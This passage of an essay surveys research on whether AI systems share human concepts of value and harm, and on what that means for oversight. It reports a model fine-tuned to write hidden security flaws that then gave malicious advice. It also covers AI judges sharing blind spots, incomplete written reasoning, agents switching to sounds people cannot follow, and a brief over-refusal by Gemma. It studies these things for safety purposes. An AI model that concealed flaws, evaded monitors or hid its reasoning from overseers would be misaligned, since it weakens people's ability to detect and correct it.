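Studies of children are less consistent. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether children aged 7 to 10 could work out that someone else holds a false belief. Totally blind children scored lower than sighted ones, but the size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability. By contrast, *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found that visually impaired children showed an effective understanding of other minds when the tasks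 were suitably verbal. The paper suggests that the children used language to make up for missing facial expressions and gestures. Many of the children were older, however, so the study may have missed an early delay.

Blind and sighted people may apply the same emotional words to different events. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions by blind people* describes a study by Dario Galati and a colleague in which 19 congenitally blind and 20 sighted adults, among others, recalled emotional episodes from daily life. Both groups mostly reported the same emotions. But sighted people's examples of disgust mainly involved unpleasant sights, while blind people's mostly involved others behaving badly, such as refusing to help them. An instruction not to disgust people might therefore bring different situations to mind for each group. The difference probably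 reflects how others treat blind people as well as the lack of sight itself.

Evidence about moral judgement is more indirect. In experiments, people who relied more on visual thinking were more likely to disapprove of sacrificing one person to save several. Disapproval fell when a visual task interfered with their imagination, apparently because people picture the victim more vividly than those who would survive. This suggests that imagery can affect moral judgements. However, the experiments compared styles of thinking rather than blind and sighted people, and a blind person might imagine the victim's voice just as vividly.

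So sight isn't necessary for understanding much of what other people care about, and the pain study suggests that it isn't sufficient either. A camera might help a system notice that someone has fallen, but how bad the fall is depends on what it does to the person, which the system has to learn some other way.

### Does the world supply the concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a more optimistic view, that AI systems will acquire many human concepts whatever their senses. Alignment researcher John Wentworth, who proposed it, observes that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are usually enough to predict its effects on the rest of the room. Any learner with limited memory would do well to track these quantities and ignore the individual molecules.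 Wentworth argues that ordinary concepts, such as "tree", summarise the world in a similar way.

If human values are also natural abstractions, or depend only on concepts that are, a system could learn what "harm" means by learning to predict the world. Developers would then have to direct the system towards a concept it already had, which should be easier than teaching the concept from scratch.

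Critics doubt both the theory and its application to values. In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that Wentworth's mathematical results fell well short of proving his main claims, and that there had been too few experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects a powerful system's thoughts to be built from concepts very unlike ours. The hypothesis also has to explain why people who live in the same world differ in their concepts of colour, direction and knowing how to ski. Wentworth can reply that these differences are small compared with what people share, but even small differences in what counts as harm could matter a great deal.

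Values seem a harder case than trees because how much something matters to people needn't match how much it affects everything else. Someone who hides severe pain may behave almost normally, so the pain has little effect on anything far away. A system that kept only the information most useful for predicting the wider world might treat the pain as a minor detail. But people talk and write about hidden pain, so learning about it would help a system predict what they write. The hypothesis may therefore be more plausible for systems trained on human language than for systems that learn only by observing physical events.

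### Similarity judgements and moral ones

Even if human-like concepts don't develop automatically, they may make values easier to learn. People can't rate every possible action, so a system has to generalise from the actions they have rated, and how it generalises depends on which actions it treats as alike.

Suppose people rate taking a friend's bicycle without asking as −1 (wrong) and withdrawing their own money from a bank as +1 (acceptable). Two systems use a weighted average of these ratings to predict how people would rate taking money from a friend's wallet. The first compares actions by who owns what is taken, so it gives the bicycle a weight of 0.9 and the bank 0.1, and predicts −0.8. The second compares them by whether they involve money, so it gives the bicycle 0.3 and the bank 0.7, and predicts +0.4. The systems learn from the same ratings but disagree about whether taking the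 money is wrong.

Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Tom Griffiths tested this idea by having learners repeatedly choose between written descriptions of actions and rewarding each choice based on people's judgements of that action. The learners differed in how they measured the similarity between actions, and some used measures from language models. Those whose similarity judgements were closer to people's made fewer bad choices while learning and generalised better to new actions. This held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

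This is good evidence that human-like representations help a system learn values, but it doesn't show that human-like senses do. The actions were described in words, and the language models that judged them could have learned from text what people find similar. A system with a camera might still compare actions by how they look. Handing someone a gift and handing them a bribe can look identical, though most people would judge them very differently.

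The learners also had the advantage that every choice produced a reward reflecting what people thought of it. Real-world feedback is often late, mistaken or absent. A learner with human-like similarity judgements may need fewer corrections, but it will learn the wrong lesson if people reward an action whose harm they haven't noticed.

### Knowing what people value and valuing it

A system could understand human values perfectly and still not act on them. The learner in the mazes calculated how much someone wanted to reach each goal, but its designers would have to add a separate step to make it help the person get there. A fraudster could use the same calculation to find out what a victim most wants to hear.

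People can also understand values without being moved by them. In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser reported that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Ignorance of right and wrong does not easily explain their crimes. They seem to have cared less about the difference, although a questionnaire about dilemmas may have missed subtler gaps in their understanding.

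Big Think describes a study of patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease, which can damage the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Several couldn't predict when other people would be afraid, yet they thought it was wrong to frighten people. Someone like this could want to avoid causing fear and still cause it by mistake. A system with good intentions and a poor concept of harm would have the same problem, and instructing it to try harder wouldn't solve it.

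The gap between understanding values and adopting them is especially clear in language models. To predict what people write, a model has to learn how both honest people and swindlers talk, and it can't adopt the values of both. Alignment training then makes some behaviours more likely than others. A model's ability to explain why cruelty is wrong shows that it has the relevant information, but not that it opposes cruelty, because the same information would help it write a convincing villain.

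Further training can also change how a model behaves without obviously changing what it understands. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it didn't mention to the user. Afterwards, it sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. A second model, trained on similar code for users who said they needed it for a security class, didn't do this. The first model probably still had the concept of harm, since practice at writing flawed code gives a model little reason to lose it. More likely, the training made it tend to act like a different kind of character, one of the many it had learned about from text.

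Better concepts could make a badly motivated system more dangerous. If it understands well what people count as harm, it can predict which harms they will overlook, whereas a system without that understanding may cause harm in ways they quickly notice. Developers therefore need to monitor what a system does when its goals and instructions might conflict, as well as test what it understands.

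## Overseeing a system through human concepts

People oversee AI systems mostly in human terms, by reading a system's explanations, labeling patterns in its internal numbers with human words, and writing rules for it in ordinary language. These methods depend on shared concepts. If people and the system agree about broad categories but not about details, oversight can seem to work and still miss problems.

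### Explanations, labels and rules

A model's explanation can use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught a small version of Google's Gemma a made-up word that meant a one-sentence answer. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, it suggested "lack", among others. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never learned the made-up word, from 37 sentences to 4. Someone who read that a model had aimed for "a lack answer" would probably think the answer was missing something, not that it was short. People and models presumably use "lack" the same way in most sentences, so ordinary conversation wouldn't reveal the difference.

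Labels for a model's internal features can mislead similarly. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as a knight outpost (a square where enemy pawns can't drive a knight away), with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. A researcher who found the outpost concept in an early layer might conclude that the network moved its knight for the reason a person would, when the later layers relied on something else. Alternatively, the deeper layers could still contain the human concept in a form that is harder to detect.

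Rules depend on shared concepts because nobody can write down every case. Suppose a marking guide reserves the top grade for essays with "no errors". Experienced examiners may ignore a single misplaced comma, while an AI system that understands what an error is marks the essay down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge that apply written criteria. Both gave lower grades than human raters, and they made many of the same mistakes. Telling the language models to attend to each rule's scope and to words such as "not" didn't solve the problem. The judges may have read the rules too literally or missed conventions that the raters took for granted, but they may also have tended to avoid top grades. The raters also sometimes disagreed.

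### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People can also try to learn a system's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that people didn't already have.

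AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game, and it represents each position as a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rated worse. They searched for a set of weights that would give positions in the preferred continuation higher scores, where a position's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight. For example, if a position in the preferred continuation is (4, 1, 2) and one in a worse continuation is (1, 3, 2), the weights (1, 0, 0) give them scores of 4 and 1. The researchers favoured sets with few non-zero weights and treated each set they found as a candidate concept.

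Many candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers kept only those that were teachable and new. They first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving a concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce a concept's weights better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

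Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts, with each working on three or four. They first solved puzzles involving these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

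| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before teaching and 47% afterwards. Their scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With so few puzzles per concept, some of these changes could be due to chance or to differences in difficulty. They may also have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas, but a comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have been a better test.

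If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they came to share them with a program that has no human senses. The teaching relied on examples, and it helped that AlphaZero and the grandmasters already had the same rules, board and aim. In chess, people can also test an unfamiliar idea by playing on and seeing who wins. An AI system's concept of fairness would be harder to learn this way, because no result would show that its judgement was better.

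Such knowledge can be hard to put into words. For one of the concepts, Schut and colleagues could explain the individual moves, but not exactly what made them examples of the same concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a black pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had wanted. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, which made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare for an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four.

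An overseer might therefore learn to recognise a machine concept without being able to name it. This could help them predict what the system will do, but they would struggle to write the concept into a rule or describe it to a colleague. The study also provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because it selected for teachable ones. Some of the rejected candidates probably weren't concepts at all, but others may have been important and too hard to teach.

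### New words for machine concepts

One response is to invent new words for a model's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that familiar labels encourage people to see their own concepts in a model. OpenAI researchers found a part of a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that the network's version of sentiment might differ from theirs.

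Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that relying on long combinations of existing words would make communication very awkward, even if such combinations can describe anything. Someone without the word "house" could describe one each time, but would find it harder to form new ideas such as "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that the gap will close by itself as models improve, because systems that surpass people will probably have more concepts that people lack.

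Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. In one experiment, researchers trained a word on answers that Gemma had scored highly, so that the word would capture what Gemma rates as good. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest, so the word had helped to reveal something about how it scores answers. The effect was small, though. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 to answers meant to be extremely good and 3.2 to answers meant to be the opposite.

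In the later study where they discovered "lack", Hewitt and colleagues tested new words for seven kinds of behaviour. They measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. Gemma's usual responses averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so closing 98% of the gap would mean writing about two sentences. They also asked Gemma what each word meant, then replaced the word with Gemma's synonyms or with a longer description that Gemini had compiled from Gemma's answers.

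| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Using the word "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, long descriptions worked nearly as well as new words, which supports the objection that existing words are mostly enough. But the description for using "like" failed badly, and an overseer who relied on it would have missed most of what the new word did.

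This method tests whether a description has the right effect on a model, but not whether people would understand it. "Lack" does fairly well on the test but would still mislead a human reader. The description of a word for wrong answers called for random words and sentences cut short. It closed 127% of the gap, which means it made the answers even worse than the examples, but a reader might not have guessed from it that the word simply meant "incorrect".

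The researchers chose all seven behaviours themselves, so people already had ways to describe them. A better test of a machine concept used answers that were more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given a new word for them, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The word gave people some control over the concept but didn't show them what the answers had in common.

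### When AI systems judge each other

People can't read everything AI systems write, so developers increasingly use AI models to check other models. A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. When models and people list properties for words, the models' lists resemble one another more than they resemble people's, which suggests that the models may also share mistakes.

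Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of zero would mean that they agree no more than independent models would. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

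Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen had scored 41% and the Llama 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test.

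The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show what causes the similarity or test whether it also appears in longer written answers. The models they studied are now old, but later work has found the same problem in newer ones.

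Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine models from seven families could tell if one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Here *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The corresponding figure for people was 5.8, so their errors overlapped much less.

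All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. About half of the errors on these questions came from labeling something a contradiction when most people didn't. The models may therefore share a broader concept of contradiction than people have, or they may have learned similar habits from similar training data. Either way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because their unanimous answers were right 91% of the time, while those of equally accurate independent judges would almost always have been right.

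Stronger judges don't remove the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better and compared several panels on the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
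| Six strong models with the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strong models from different companies were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would all disagree with a wrong answer in the key. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately altered up to 10% of the labels for a panel of ten weaker judges, the correlation barely changed. But labelling mistakes could matter more for judges that make few mistakes of their own.

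A panel that mixed strong and weak models was more independent but slightly less accurate than a panel of the three strong models. On a second set of questions, where the strong models had little advantage, the mixed panel did best. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' study, strong models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with each other. *SynthAVE* (2026) found less overlap between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

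More sophisticated ways of combining votes can't do much if the judges share a blind spot. In Kohli's study, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find which mistakes the judges share. For questions about values, people would have to provide those answers, and the examples would need to include the difficult cases where AI judges are most likely to agree with each other and disagree with people.

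### What overseers gain from similar models

Similarity between models also helps, because researchers who work out what an internal direction means in one model may be able to find it in another. When Murphy and Brostow transferred directions tied to words between language models, a simple rotation achieved 92% of the effect of a more flexible conversion. An overseer might therefore be able to reuse some labels across models, but would still need to check them, because a direction can mean much the same thing in two models without matching the human concept.

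Chlapanis and colleagues found that models contain more information about human concepts than their unprompted answers suggest. Overseers can therefore learn more by asking a direct question, such as whether a plan would humiliate anyone, than by waiting for the issue to come up in the model's answers. But they have to think of the question, which they can't do if they lack the concept.

### Keeping a model's reasoning in words

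Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so overseers can read it. Xie and Alanwar argue that a model should use language to communicate with people but not necessarily to think. They point out that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's minds. Words also leave out a great deal. The word "car" may make a listener imagine a box on four wheels, but it doesn't specify which car the speaker means.

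A model that reasons in words has to fit each step into the limited form of human language. Xie and Alanwar cite models that reason in images, or directly in their internal numbers, and do better on several tasks than models that reason in words. Human language also suits the speed of human listeners. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second across 17 languages, and machines can exchange information far faster. In a 2025 demonstration, two voice agents identified each other as AI systems and switched from English to modem-like sounds that people could not follow.

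Xie and Alanwar accept that a model would be harder to audit if it gave up language internally. The modem-like sounds are a fairly mild example, because such sounds can carry ordinary words that software turns back into text. Reasoning in internal numbers may never have been in words. To understand it, overseers might need to do something like what Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. That work took a great deal of analysis and the time of four world champions, and the researchers still had no name for some of the concepts.

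Written reasoning is much easier to inspect, but it supports only limited conclusions. If a model writes that a plan would hurt someone, an overseer has good reason to investigate. If the model doesn't mention harm, the overseer can't conclude that the plan is harmless or that harm played no part in the model's reasoning, because models often leave out relevant information they have. The words can also mean something slightly different to the model, as "lack" did.

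How useful readable reasoning is depends on what else overseers can check. If a computer can verify every step of a model's proof, people can trust the result without knowing how the model found it. No such check exists for a judgement about whether a plan treats people fairly. Readable reasoning is more useful there, even if it makes the model slower or less capable, because it lets people notice when the model's idea of fairness differs from theirs.
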